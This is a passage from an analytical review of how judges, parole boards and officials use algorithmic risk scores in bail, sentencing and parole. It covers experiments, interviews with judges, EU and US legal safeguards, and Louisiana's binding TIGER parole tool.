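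Participants also gave estimates above the tool's more often for Black defendants (30%) than for white defendants (22%). Race did not explain this gap once the researchers accounted for other facts about the defendants. Participants raised their estimates for people with more arrests, convictions and missed court dates, which the tool had already counted, and Black defendants had more of these on average. Judges in New York City also seem to have counted criminal history twice.

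Race mattered more directly in a set of Dutch experiments in which participants saw a prediction of a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence about the teacher. They did not generally defer to an algorithm more than to a human expert, so there was no sign of automation bias. But they were more inclined to accept a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. This happened whether the advice came from an algorithm or a person, which suggests that the advice gave people a reason to act on a prejudice they already had.

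A later version with 1,345 civil servants did not show this pattern. It took place shortly after a scandal over Dutch authorities' use of a discriminatory algorithm in childcare benefits, which may have made officials unusually alert to bias. Civil servants may also behave differently from the public, or the earlier result may have been due to chance.

### When a score changes what the decision is about

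Bail judges must weigh the risk of misconduct against the defendant's liberty, the harm jail would do to the defendant and their family, and the defendant's ability to prepare a defence. A risk tool gives a number only for the risk of misconduct. If seeing that number makes judges care more about risk and less about the rest, the advice has changed the basis of the decision, even if judges remain free to reject every recommendation.

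Earlier experiments could not isolate this effect. In one, 83 law students gave a high-risk defendant a longer sentence and a low-risk defendant a shorter one when they saw a risk assessment. The students might have changed their estimate of the risk or given the same estimate more weight, and either could have produced these sentences. Skeem and colleagues' experiment with judges had the same limitation.

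In *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, Green and Chen (2021) separated risk estimates from decisions by assigning the two tasks to different people. In the bail part of the study, about a quarter of the 1,040 participants estimated each defendant's risk, and the rest decided whether to release or detain the defendant. Half of the participants saw a tool's estimate, given as a percentage without a recommendation. The researchers used the participants' average estimate for each defendant to measure how risky that defendant seemed to the people making decisions with the same information. They did not ask anyone to do both tasks, because asking for an estimate would have drawn people's attention to risk.

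Among participants without the tool, every extra ten points of perceived risk multiplied the odds of detention by 1.82. With the tool, it multiplied them by 2.39. The published results imply these chances of detention:

| Perceived risk | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 28% | 22% |
| 60% | 70% | 79% |

The perceived risk is the same in each row, so a better estimate cannot explain the difference. Participants with the tool gave more weight to risk, which made detention less likely for people who seemed safe and more likely for those who seemed dangerous. Overall, detention fell slightly, from 44.5% to 42.1%. In the researchers' simulations, the change in weighting reduced detention for both races, but more for white defendants, because Black defendants had higher estimated risk on average. This widened the racial gap in detention from 5.6 to 7.5 percentage points.

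Another 1,100 participants judged applications for government home improvement loans, which are meant to help people whom banks turn away. The tool lowered participants' average estimate of default risk from 38.5% to 24.3%, but they rejected about as many applicants as before. Green and Chen conclude that the tool made people more cautious at every level of risk. Their simulations suggest that without this added caution, the rejection rate would have fallen to about 15% instead of staying near 23%.

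The loan result may have a simpler explanation. The people who estimated risk earned a bonus for accuracy, but the people who made decisions did not. If the second group paid less attention to the tool, they may not have come to see the applicants as being as safe as the first group did, and their rejection rate would have stayed much the same. The bail result is harder to explain this way because decisions did change. But the tool may also have made participants' estimates more alike. Their decisions would then have followed the average estimate more closely, even if each person gave risk the same weight as before. The researchers say their data rule out a related explanation, that the tool only made people more confident in their estimates.

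Participants did not seem to notice any change. Those who had seen the tool were less supportive of basing decisions on risk than those who hadn't, although their own decisions depended more on risk.

If judges react in the same way, the right to override gives limited protection, because a judge can't correct for a shift in her own priorities that she is unaware of. Override rates would not reveal the shift either, because there may be no recommendation to override. The officials who choose what the printout shows would also share control. If they include the risk of a new arrest but not, for example, the chance that a defendant will lose a job while in jail, they may influence how judges balance the two without recommending anything.

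### The warning Wisconsin requires

The Wisconsin court in *Loomis* tried to keep judges in control by requiring a written warning about the limits of COMPAS scores. *Machine advice with a warning about machine limitations* (Engel and Grgić-Hlača, 2021) tested the warning on 878 members of the public with jury experience, using 50 past cases with known outcomes.

The warning changed participants' confidence and their estimates of risk, but not their bail decisions. It also didn't make them better at identifying the defendants who later reoffended. Rewriting the warning in plain language or adding that the predictions were not very accurate made little difference. The result was the same whether or not participants made their own decision before seeing the prediction.

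A stronger warning, which combined striking graphics with feedback on each case and payment for correct answers, reduced how often people followed the advice. But Engel and Grgić-Hlača report that participants then rejected the advice more in the cases where it was closer to the truth. A general warning gives people a reason to trust the tool less, but it does not help them decide which predictions to distrust. The limits listed in the Wisconsin warning have the same weakness. A judge who learns that a tool's national sample may not fit Wisconsin still does not know whether a particular score is too high or too low.

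### Advice that comes with reasons

In the bail experiments above, the advice was a percentage or a yes-or-no prediction. A language model can also write several paragraphs explaining its recommendation. Ben-Michael and colleagues compared a language model's decisions with those of Dane County's commissioners, but the commissioners never saw its advice, so the comparison does not show how they would have responded to it.

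*No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) reports that biased hiring recommendations from language models altered people's decisions (cited in Lee, Alvero and colleagues, *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, 2026). This finding does not establish whether the reasons given with the advice made it more persuasive than a bare score would have been.

In court, a model's reasons could plausibly help a judge catch its mistakes or make her more likely to follow its advice. If a model writes that a defendant has missed three court dates and the file shows one, the judge can find that mistake, whereas a score of 5 out of 6 gives her nothing so specific to check. But in the experiments with dice and sentencing, a high number seems to have led to longer sentences by making incriminating arguments easier to think of, and a language model would supply those arguments itself.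 Its explanation could also change the weight a judge gives to risk more than a score does, because it would present some considerations as important and leave others out.

To separate these effects, researchers would need to give some judges only the recommendation and others the same recommendation with reasons, some of them wrong in ways the case file reveals. Half of each group could record a decision before seeing the advice. The experiments with scores give little reason to assume that deciding first would be enough to protect a judge, but they did not test written arguments.

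### From written cases to real courts

*The Impact of Algorithmic Risk Assessments on Human Predictions and its Analysis* (2021) gives two reasons why results from online participants may not carry over to courts. The participants are not experts, and they usually make predictions rather than decisions. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues deliberately recruited members of the public because judges' experience of such tools and local attitudes to jail vary, which would have made it harder to isolate the effect of the advice. Green and Chen point out that judges show many of the same biases as other people in experiments. It is therefore reasonable to look for the same behaviour in court, but not to assume it will be equally strong.

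The low stakes in these experiments probably make some effects smaller than they would be in court. Participants won't be blamed if a defendant commits another crime, so fear of blame can hardly affect their answers unless researchers imitate it with money. Paying a few pence for accuracy also doesn't reproduce a judge's sense of responsibility, which might make judges check the tool's advice more carefully or defer to it more.

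Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that participants in experiments receive only relevant facts, and the same kinds of facts in every case, while judges deal with police reports, victims' statements and other distractions. This probably makes participants better at predicting than they would be in court, but it also means they have no useful facts that the tool lacks. The experiments are therefore poor evidence on whether judges' overrides are justified, but better evidence on how people combine a score with information the tool also uses.

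Green and Chen avoided the selective labels problem by using only defendants whom courts had released before trial, whose outcomes were known. This sample leaves out the people whom judges had considered too dangerous to release, and advice might work differently in those cases.

Lee and colleagues avoided most of these problems by testing professionals' real decisions, although in university admissions rather than criminal justice. During the 2021–22 admissions cycle, officers at a selective American university saw a score from 1 to 10 beside each of 19,545 applications. The researchers had built two models of similar accuracy, trained on slightly different past data, and chose at random which model's score to show. The models gave different scores to 73% of applicants. The officers did not know which model's score they were seeing, and nobody told them when the other model gave a different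 one. The experiment therefore tested whether an arbitrary difference in the score affected admissions, not whether officers became more careful when they knew a score was uncertain.

Showing the higher of the two scores raised an applicant's chance of admission by 0.42 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.33, so the true effect may be zero. An increase of about one percentage point is also consistent with the data. Only about 4% of the applicants whose scores differed were admitted, so an increase of that size would raise an applicant's chances by roughly a quarter. Lee and colleagues nevertheless conclude that their data rule out a substantial effect.

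The officers may have paid little attention to the scores, or they may have used them but treated small differences as unimportant. The university presented the score as a rough guide to which applications deserved attention, with no cut-off that turned it into a recommendation. In Virginia, one point could decide whether the cover sheet recommended diversion, and in the tool's early years sentences changed sharply at that cut-off. The two settings differ in many other ways, but an arbitrary difference in scores seems more likely to affect people when an official form turns the score into a yes or no.

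## Interviews with judges and observation of courts

In experiments, researchers show participants the advice. Judges at work may never look at it, or may mention it only when it suits them, and court records rarely show whether either happens. A few researchers have therefore asked judges how they use risk tools, and some have observed court hearings.

### Judges who ignored the advice

Pennsylvania introduced a risk tool for sentencing in July 2020, ten years after its legislature ordered one. The tool gives each person 0 to 18 points for facts such as age, gender, earlier convictions and the current offence. A small box on the sentencing form reads "Additional Information" if the person is at low or high risk and "NA" otherwise. The judge does not see the points or a risk level. "Additional Information" is a recommendation to find out more before sentencing, usually by ordering a report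 on the person's background. Officials hoped these reports would help judges find people suited to an alternative sentence.

*Ghosting the Machine* (Pruss, 2023) reports interviews with 15 judges in five counties, three probation officers, and four current or former staff of the state's sentencing commission. Only two of the judges said they regularly looked at the box, and neither could remember a case in which it had affected their decision to order a report. Others called the tool "useless" or "a non-thing". The commission's figures support these accounts, because judges ordered reports about as often after the tool came into use as before.

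Many of these judges had never read the advice. Several asked Pruss to show them where it appeared on the form. One did not believe that the county used such a tool and phoned a supervising judge during the interview. An auditor counting overrides would nonetheless record a disagreement whenever one of these judges did not order a report the tool recommended. A judge who ordered a report in every trial case would appear to follow every such recommendation without having seen one.

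Pruss argues that distrust of algorithms is not the main explanation. A small majority of the judges supported using risk tools at some stage of a case, and one self-described "cheerleader" for them preferred the more detailed tool that the county already had. Judges usually raised doubts about accuracy or bias only after Pruss asked about their concerns.

She blames the way the state designed and introduced the tool. Each county had its own customs for background reports, and judges did not want to change theirs. Nearly half of the judges found the reports unhelpful. In response to more than 100 public submissions, most of them hostile, the commission had removed the score and a chart of risk levels, which left judges with a vague label. Its training campaign then coincided with the start of the pandemic. Judges ignored the tool in every county, even though the counties differed widely in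 how they used reports, so the vague label and poor training may have been enough on their own to make judges ignore it.

Some judges had a good reason to reject the recommendation, because a report can take 60 days or more and a low-risk defendant might spend that time in jail. One judge refused to keep someone in jail for eight more weeks "because some computer program said so".

Only 17% of the judges Pruss approached agreed to talk. She thinks those who did were probably more interested in risk tools than most judges, which would make actual use even lower. Pruss also discloses that she has taken part in campaigns against such technology. The commission's figures are therefore important support, since they come from the body that built the tool.

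### Scores as cover for a decision

*Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (Esthappan, 2024) describes judges who used risk scores selectively. The study draws on interviews with 27 judges, 44% of those who handled pretrial hearings in four large urban courts, and on 50 hours of observation in one of the courts. Esthappan argues that judges cite or dismiss a score depending on which pressure they face: too little time, conflicting legal duties, or public opinion.

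A judge whom Esthappan calls Brown said that when he sees a high score, he looks for the reason behind it and decides whether he agrees. But he also said that scores help most when he has rushed into court unprepared, because he can open the file and go straight to the number. By his own account, he relies on the score most when he is unprepared, which is also when he checks it least. This is close to automation bias, although he did not describe a case in which a score had misled him.

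Judge Garcia gave legal reasons for departing from scores in both directions. She described dismissing a high score for a 62-year-old charged with possessing 0.1 grams of crack, because the score came from a long criminal record. Months later, Esthappan watched a lawyer point to the low score of a client accused of a violent felony involving a gun with a high-capacity magazine. Garcia interrupted him to order detention. She was considering the weapon, which the tool did not count, whereas in the drug case she gave less weight to a record it had already counted. Neither example shows whether her predictions were better than the tool's.

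Judge Hall was the most direct in saying that judges sometimes use a score to justify a decision that a victim opposes. If a victim wants the defendant locked up, for example, the judge can say that the law and the score require a bond instead.

This is better evidence for the shared-blame account than the anecdotes from New York and Milwaukee, because a judge is describing his own practice. But it doesn't show whether the score changed the outcome. If Hall would have set the same bond anyway, the score gave him a way to explain his decision but had no effect on the defendant. If he would otherwise have given in to the victim, the score led to a release by making that decision easier to defend. In both cases, court records would show that his decision agreed with the score.

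Esthappan concludes that judges use scores mainly to legitimise harsh decisions. The article's examples better support the broader claim that judges use scores selectively. Hall used a score to defend leniency, and Garcia ordered detention despite one. Esthappan's argument about incentives is stronger, since many judges worried about being publicly blamed if a release went wrong. Judges in one county spoke of a local newspaper rule, meaning they tried to avoid decisions that might put them in the next day's paper.

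Most of the hearings Esthappan watched opened with the judge announcing that a "statistically validated risk assessment" guided the day's decisions. When judges went against a score, they routinely said they were doing so "despite the" score and added a brief remark about the case. Such formulaic reasons are weak evidence of what influenced a judge. This is a problem for the Wisconsin court's rule in *Loomis*, which depends on judges explaining what else supported the sentence.

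### What judges say in surveys

*Judging Risk* (Garrett and Monahan, 2020) surveyed all 161 judges of Virginia's felony courts about the state's risk tool for nonviolent offenders and received 85 anonymous replies. About half of the respondents said they always or almost always considered its results, and another third said they usually did. One judge reported paying very little attention to the worksheets and added, "I also don't go to psychics." About half of the respondents relied equally on the tool and on their own experience, while a third relied mainly on experience.

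The judges answered in late 2017 and early 2018, long after the tool's clearest effect on sentences had faded. They may have considered the recommendation and found that other facts usually outweighed it. They may also have overstated their use of an official tool, or the judges who used it may have been more likely to reply.

In the 2016 fiscal year, individual judges gave alternative sentences to between 7% and 85% of the people the tool rated low risk. Each judge had only about 20 such people, so chance explains some of that range, but a shortage of alternatives probably explains more. Seven in ten judges called the treatment programmes and other options in their area less than adequate, and three-quarters said that having more would change their sentences. One described a thirteen-week wait for a first mental health appointment. Garrett and Monahan also found that judges imposed more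 alternative sentences where more treatment was available. A judge in an area with no treatment places might agree that a defendant is low risk but have no alternative to offer him.

Virginia had done little to explain the tool. New judges saw two slides about it in a 26-slide presentation and received no further training.

Judges in the survey also gave their views on a rule that would make them write down a reason whenever they refused an alternative sentence to a low-risk person. Six in ten thought the rule would lead to more alternative sentences, but two-thirds opposed it, and several complained about the paperwork. Most of these judges therefore expected a small added task to change decisions, but a written reason also exposes a judge to criticism, and their answers don't show how much of the change would come from that and how much from the extra work.

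In a national survey by DeMichele and colleagues (2019), cited by Esthappan, 63% of judges said they always or often agreed with pretrial scores, but 79% said they always or often made decisions consistent with the tool's recommendations. At least 16% therefore often decided in line with a tool whose scores they did not often agree with. This may indicate some deference, but judges may also have reached the same decision for their own reasons, or objected to a score while finding the recommended conditions sensible.

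### A better predictor that lawyers left unused

Even people who want a tool may hardly use it. In *Barriers to Adopting Predictive Algorithms*, Abrams, Collopy and colleagues (2026) gave public defenders, who represent people unable to afford a lawyer, software that predicted their clients' sentences. The lawyers had expressed strong interest beforehand, and the software predicted sentences more accurately than they did. But they used it so little that the researchers could not measure whether it affected sentences.

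Zhao, a student who worked with Abrams, describes what appears to be the same project, a year-long pilot in the Las Vegas public defender's office. The researchers offered randomly chosen lawyers predictions for randomly chosen cases, to help in plea bargaining. Each prediction took account of the client's offence, record and age, and of the judge. Lawyers had to log in to a separate website to see the predictions.

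Interviews and a prediction quiz suggested several reasons for the low use. Lawyers were reluctant to change their routines and doubted that the software would help. Some distrusted it because it lacked information they had, even though it was more accurate. Ethical questions about its design also reduced their trust.

The login probably discouraged some lawyers, but judges also ignored Pennsylvania's recommendation, which appeared automatically on a form they already used. Unlike judges, the defenders wanted to know what a court would do and had no power to decide the sentence. Their reaction also doesn't show that public defenders dislike AI in general. In *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025), an interview study, defenders saw the most promise in software that transcribes and summarises evidence, though cost, confidentiality and poor quality were barriers to using it.

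### Discretion moves to the staff who enter the data

Sarah Brayne and Angèle Christin (2020) compared Brayne's fieldwork in the Los Angeles Police Department with Christin's in criminal courts. They found that police and legal professionals resented predictive tools as a threat to their skills and a way for managers to watch them. Some were slow to use the tools, and some obscured or manipulated the data the tools relied on. Brayne and Christin argue that such tools move discretion to parts of an organisation where outsiders are less likely to see it, rather than removing it.

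One such place is the office where staff fill in the tool's questions. Esthappan summarises research, including a Canadian study of probation by Hannah-Moffat and colleagues (2009), in which officers adjusted the answers until the result matched their own view of the person. On Kentucky's old checklist, one answer could change a defendant's risk level. From March 2011, a pending case added 7 points, and people with 14 or more were rated high risk. Suppose a defendant had 8 points from the other questions, and the court employee was unsure whether an old charge was still open. Answering "no" would leave him at moderate risk and, once the new law took effect, with a recommendation for release without money bail. Answering "yes" would give him 15 points and no such recommendation. If the judge then set money bail, the records would show no override, even though the employee's answer had removed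 the advice to release him.

Some tools leave staff much more room to steer scores than others. Three of the four tools in Esthappan's courts counted education or employment, which staff learned about by interviewing the defendant, and one counted the defendant's attitudes. An auditor can check all of the PSA's inputs against official records. None of the interview studies measured how often staff steer scores, and Virginia's scores showed no sign of steering.

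Staff can also influence judges without changing the risk score. Probation officers in Pennsylvania have wide discretion over what they include in background reports, and Pruss learned that in one county the reports recommend a specific sentence. A judge there could ignore the risk tool and still follow an officer's advice. Judges told Pruss that the reports rarely changed their minds, but people have trouble noticing this kind of influence.

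### What judges may not notice about themselves

Nine of the 15 judges Pruss interviewed said that judges dislike taking instructions from anyone, and none of the nine thought this applied to them. Seven thought they sentenced better than other judges. Garrett and Monahan cite a survey of 137 judges by Chanenson and Hyatt (2016) in which many believed their judgment was more accurate than a risk tool. Some may be right, but in the mid-Atlantic city Angelova and colleagues studied, about nine in ten bail judges did worse than the tool.

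Judges may defer to a tool without noticing. The people in Green and Chen's bail experiment did not seem to notice that seeing a score had made them give more weight to risk. A judge who changed in the same way could honestly tell an interviewer that the score had made no difference.

Pruss's main finding does not depend on judges' insight into their own thinking, because a judge who doesn't know where the recommendation appears on the form can't have deferred to it. Hall's admission is also fairly credible, because it does not flatter him. The claim that a score is only one factor among many is much weaker evidence, since a judge who relied heavily on the score might sincerely say the same.

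A randomised trial could test judges' claims about how much a tool influences them. Researchers could compare each judge's own estimate with how much that judge's decisions differ with and without the advice. Dane County had too few commissioners for a useful comparison, so the trial would need to cover many courts.

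## Legal and design safeguards for human judgment

Without waiting for such trials, lawmakers have adopted different rules to keep people in control of decisions that software informs. The EU's AI Act requires that people be able to oversee the tools, the EU's highest court looks at how much a decision depends on a score, and a Virginia statute requires an official to make the decision.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

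The AI Act, adopted in 2024, puts its heaviest duties on uses it classes as high-risk. These include tools that assess the risk of reoffending for law enforcement authorities, and tools that help judges research facts and law or apply the law to a case. Article 14 requires makers to design such systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. Another article requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

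Article 14 concerns what people are able to do, but the main difficulty in the court studies was how they behaved. ICE's officers could reject advice to detain someone, subject to a supervisor's approval, but almost never did. Bail judges in the mid-Atlantic city rejected advice freely, and most of them did worse than the tool. Both tools would probably still pass a test of whether a person can reverse the output.

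None of this applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) set a start date of 2 December 2027 for these uses, partly because the technical standards that makers need were late. Systems already in use by then generally come under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards, but public authorities must make their systems comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The regulation also relaxed organisations' training duty from ensuring that their staff understand AI to taking measures to support that understanding.

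The Act may not cover the simplest tools, such as the PSA, because it defines AI as systems that infer how to produce their outputs. The PSA only adds up fixed points.

### When a score counts as the decision

With some exceptions, Article 22 of the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, prohibits decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly serious effects on someone. Until 2023, an organisation could argue that the rule did not apply if an employee made the final decision.

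SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates scores for how likely people are to repay, and banks use the scores to decide on loans. A person who had been refused a loan wanted to know how SCHUFA had reached the score. SCHUFA argued that it had decided nothing, because the bank made its own decision. The Court of Justice of the European Union rejected this view in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). It ruled that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it, as quoted in the National Law Review. Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023) describes the ruling as the court's first interpretation of Article 22 of the GDPR.

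Otherwise Article 22 would have protected nobody in this position, because the bank could have said that its employee made the decision. The agency, which alone knew how the score worked, could have said that the bank made it.

An example with invented numbers shows how this differs from asking who signs. Two banks each receive 100 applications from people with low scores.

| | Bank A | Bank B |
|---|---|---|
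| Who signs the refusal | An employee | An employee |
| Refusals when staff see the score | 95 | 95 |
| Refusals if staff had not seen it | 90 | 40 |

A rule about signatures and the agreement rate both treat the banks alike. Only Bank B draws strongly on the score, because Bank A's staff would have refused most of the same people based on their applications alone. Applying the test properly therefore requires estimating how the advice affects decisions. In practice, a court may have only the refusal rate, which would make Bank A look as dependent on the score as Bank B.

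The court set no threshold for "strongly". Dane County's advice, which raised agreement by about six percentage points, would probably fall below any reasonable one. Kentucky's, which produced about a fifth of the change the legislature recommended, is harder to classify. The ruling does not bind American courts, and a separate EU directive covers police and criminal courts in Europe. The ruling's approach is still useful for criminal justice because it places legal duties on whoever produces the score, who may influence the outcome more than the person who signs the decision.

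Article 22 may change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amendments to the GDPR, and the digital rights group EDRi (2026) objects that they would weaken the prohibition. The law firm Noerr reported that the compromise text EU governments were discussing in June 2026 differed substantially from the Commission's proposal.

### Virginia's human decision-maker

The Code of Virginia's *Section 19.2-11.14* (2025) requires that the judge or other responsible official make decisions from bail and prosecution to sentencing and parole, and it prohibits making any of them "without the involvement of a human decision-maker". It also leaves a tool's recommendation or prediction open to any challenge the law already permits, but it does not seem to create a new right to see how the tool works.

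The bill's sponsor, Delegate Cliff Hayes, wanted to prevent "over-reliance" on AI, according to WVTF's *State legislators wrestled with AI this session* (2025). Earlier drafts came closer to that aim. As introduced in the Virginia General Assembly, the bill defined human oversight as a process in which a qualified person reviews and approves the tool's output. A version that passed the House, summarised by the Virginia Public Access Project (2025), prohibited using the output as the "sole basis" for a decision. The final section contains neither provision.

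A "sole basis" rule would have been easy to satisfy, since a judge can nearly always cite some other fact. The section that passed is even easier to satisfy, because a judge who follows every ticked box on a cover sheet without opening the packet has still made the decision. Virginia's sentencing tool for nonviolent offenders met this standard throughout the years when sentences on either side of its cut-off differed by nearly a quarter.

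The statute does prevent an agency from removing the official from the decision altogether. It also defines the systems it covers more broadly than the EU does, as "any machine-based system or algorithm" that generates recommendations or predictions. It therefore probably covers simple scoring formulas when software calculates the scores.

### Green's case against relying on oversight

Ben Green, who ran the bail and loan experiments with Chen, argues that rules like these can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and concluded that people cannot reliably provide the oversight these policies expect. They struggle to judge a tool's accuracy and to tell its good advice from its bad advice. The policies therefore give false reassurance, which makes it easier for agencies to adopt flawed tools. They also shift blame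 for a tool's mistakes from the people who chose it to the official who failed to catch the error.

Green would require an agency, before adopting a tool, to show that an algorithm suits the decision at all and to produce evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public or its representatives would then review the agency's justification and could reject the tool.

His description of how agencies use the promise of oversight fits several of the cases here. The Arnold Foundation, in its leaflet on the PSA, and ICE's spokesman both answered concerns about a tool by saying that a person makes the final decision. These answers show that the promise is meant to allay such concerns, though they don't prove that anyone adopted the tools because of it.

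Green's claim about people's abilities is too general. Dane County's commissioners imposed less unnecessary cash bail than they would have by following the PSA alone, and child welfare workers in Allegheny County partly corrected for scores that a software fault had made too low. In both places, people had information that the tool lacked, which was not the case in most of the experiments with simulated cases. Green could fairly reply that an agency with such officials should easily be able to produce the evidence he asks for.

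A defender of oversight could also argue that it has purposes other than catching errors. A defendant can address a judge, ask for mercy and challenge the judge's reasons on appeal. Virginia's judges spared many young defendants prison, which made the tool's policy less harsh without improving its predictions. This is a good argument for keeping the judge, but it doesn't support an agency's claim that the judge is a check on accuracy.

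A more practical reply is that a legislature determined to use a score may do so even without human oversight, as Louisiana's has. A weak right to override is then better than none, at least for people whom the tool has wrongly rated as dangerous.

### How Louisiana made a score binding

Louisiana's corrections department and researchers at Louisiana State University built a risk tool called TIGER with a $1.75 million federal grant. In a 2025 investigation with Verite News, ProPublica traced the tool to a 2014 federal programme to reduce prison populations. Prisons were to use the scores to decide who most needed counselling, addiction treatment and job training. Keith Nordyke, one of TIGER's creators, said the whole purpose was "to slow down the revolving door".

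In 2018 the parole board began to consider the scores. Some members refused parole to anyone with a moderate or high rating, but others gave more weight to a prisoner's conduct and the courses he had completed. A low score could also help a prisoner, and LSU says one was part of the reason a man won release after 44 years.

The Louisiana Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 5* (2024) ended that discretion. Previously, a low-risk rating was one of several conditions that allowed a panel to grant parole by majority vote, and someone without the rating could still be paroled by a unanimous vote. The new law requires both the rating and a unanimous vote. It took effect on 1 August 2024, according to the Louisiana Legislature's *Résumé Digest, Act 11 (SB 5)* (2024). A companion law, summarised in the Louisiana Legislature's *Résumé Digest, Act 6 (HB 9)* (2024), abolished parole for most offences committed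 from that date, so the score matters mainly to people imprisoned for earlier offences.

About 13,000 people, nearly half the state's prisoners, had moderate or high ratings, though not all of them were otherwise eligible for parole. Between August and mid-December 2024, the board cancelled at least 70 hearings because of prisoners' scores.

Calvin Alexander, a nearly blind man of 70 who uses a wheelchair, was serving 20 years for drug offences when his TIGER rating ruled out parole under the new law. He had taken the classes the board wanted and had a clean disciplinary record. Neither could change his rating, because TIGER relies mostly on facts such as age at first arrest, work history and earlier parole violations, and does not count anything a prisoner does to reform. In 2021 the board had considered Alonzo Allen, who had the same rating and a similar record. A member asked whether the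 instrument "might be wrong", and the board voted unanimously to parole him. Almost four years later he was working as a truck driver and had not violated his parole. One success doesn't show that the board's judgment was generally better than the score, but the new law prevents the board from acting on such doubts.

Parole releases have since fallen from 858 in the two years before Governor Jeff Landry took office in January 2024 to 185 in the two years after, according to a later ProPublica analysis. Hearings fell from 1,785 to 714 over the same period. At the old approval rate of 48%, the 714 hearings would have produced about 343 releases, so roughly three-quarters of the fall in releases came from holding fewer hearings and the rest from a lower approval rate.

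The score can't account for the whole drop in hearings. The law also lengthened the required period of good conduct from one year to three. The board's executive director points out that a 2017 reform had temporarily increased the number of eligible prisoners, and that those who remain have more serious convictions. Landry has also appointed five of the board's seven members, which may help explain the lower approval rate.

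Louisiana still describes its parole risk tool as advisory, even though the tool now limits whom the board can release. The Louisiana Legislature's *RS 15:574.2* allows parole "only if" the person has a low rating, but still describes the tool as available to the board "for consideration". The Louisiana Board of Pardons & Parole's *2025 Annual Report* (2026) refers to "careful, individualized reviews" informed by risk assessment. The board still reviews people with low ratings and can refuse them parole, so it can override the tool only to keep someone in prison.

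The statute lets the head of the corrections department choose the tool and does not define "low risk". A change in the scoring or the cut-off could therefore make thousands of people eligible or ineligible for parole without a vote in the legislature.

### Showing a prediction without a recommendation

Even when an official makes the final decision, the design of the advice can affect how much control the official has. One option is to show judges only the prediction, without a recommendation. The best evidence that this would matter comes from Kentucky, where adding a recommendation changed bail decisions while the predictions stayed the same.

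The form of the prediction also matters. A label such as "low" or "moderate", which Kentucky's judges also responded to, depends on where someone chose to set the cut-off. Percentages avoid that choice, but seeing them still led participants in Green and Chen's bail experiment to give more weight to risk. Removing the recommendation would probably reduce the tool's influence but not end it.

It would also remove useful pressure in places where the tool predicts better than the judges. McLaughlin and Spiess suggest a compromise in which the tool withholds its recommendation when the judge's own information is likely to be better, but this requires knowing which cases those are.

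### Recording the judge's decision first

Deciding before seeing the advice made little difference in the experiments with simulated cases, but it could give courts a useful record. If a judge entered a provisional decision, saw the printout and then entered a final one, the court would know how many decisions changed, in which direction and in whose cases, which even the Dane County trial could not show.

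The record of provisional answers would be flawed, because a judge who has read hundreds of printouts may already anticipate the recommendation, and one with 40 hearings in an afternoon may enter an answer without much thought. A court could reduce the burden by asking for a provisional answer only in a random sample of cases.

### Requiring written reasons for overrides

A written reason shows a defendant or an appeal court why a judge rejected the advice, but having to write one also pushes her to agree with the advice. The table uses the earlier worked example, in which the judge's cut-off was 0.20, with the added assumption that writing a reason takes her 9 units of effort.

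| Rule | Cut-off if the tool recommends release | Cut-off if the tool recommends detention |
|---|---|---|
| No written reasons | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Reasons for overrides only | 0.29 | 0.11 |
| Reasons for every decision | 0.20 | 0.20 |

Under the second rule, a defendant with a risk of 0.15 goes free if the tool recommends release and stays in jail if it recommends detention. Requiring the judge to give reasons for every decision removes the pressure to follow the tool, because the effort is the same whatever she decides, but it creates far more paperwork.

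Garrett and Monahan describe a lawsuit over bail in Harris County, Texas, where judges had departed from staff recommendations to release people as much as 66% of the time. A federal appeals court agreed that the county's bail system was unconstitutionally arbitrary, but it would not require judges to explain every decision in writing because of the burden of producing "50,000 written opinions per year".

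There is little evidence that requiring written reasons improves overrides. Federal probation officers had to justify each case-by-case override in writing, yet these overrides slightly reduced accuracy. Allegheny County's requirement that supervisors approve overrides had a more encouraging result, a smaller racial gap among the highest-scoring families. Pressure to agree with a tool can be worthwhile if its advice is good, but officials should then call it pressure rather than a protection for independent judgment.

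### Auditing overrides by judge and group

Regular audits could show whether departures from the advice favour some groups or come mostly from a few judges. Garrett and Monahan note that the US First Step Act of 2018 already requires a federal audit every two years of how prisons use their risk tool. They recommend continuous monitoring in the courts, with data open to independent researchers.

Audits of individual judges are less reliable when each judge has few cases. Virginia's judges each sentenced only about 20 low-risk people a year under the nonviolent tool. For a judge who diverts 45% of such people in the long run, chance alone would put the yearly rate anywhere from about 23% to 67% in most years. With 400 cases the range narrows to 40% to 50%, but dividing those cases by race widens it again. Comparing courts or pooling several years of data is more reliable than ranking judges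 each year.

An audit of overrides alone can also mislead, and probably would have at ICE. An auditor needs the total number of people released and a record of which version of the tool produced each recommendation.

Publishing each judge's override rate could put pressure on judges to follow advice to detain people. Bail judges facing re-election became more likely to follow such advice, and a public ranking might have a similar effect all year round. Nobody seems to have tested whether audits improve judges' overrides or only reduce their number.

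### Publishing changes to cut-offs

ICE's unannounced change to its immigration tool is the clearest argument for public notice of such changes. Prompt notice would have let lawyers challenge the new practice sooner. Notice would also help researchers, who need the exact date of a change to compare decisions before and after it.

A useful notice would state how many of the previous year's cases would get a different recommendation under the new cut-offs than under the old ones. Kentucky could have made this comparison before its 2011 law to show lawmakers how far the new recommendation departed from what judges were already doing.

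The EU's AI Act may leave a gap. A changed cut-off can alter thousands of recommendations, but it may not count as a "significant" change in a system's design. If it doesn't, an older public system could wait until August 2030 to comply. Publication is also a limited protection, since Louisiana's legislature made the TIGER risk tool binding in an open vote.

### Assistants that summarise and draft

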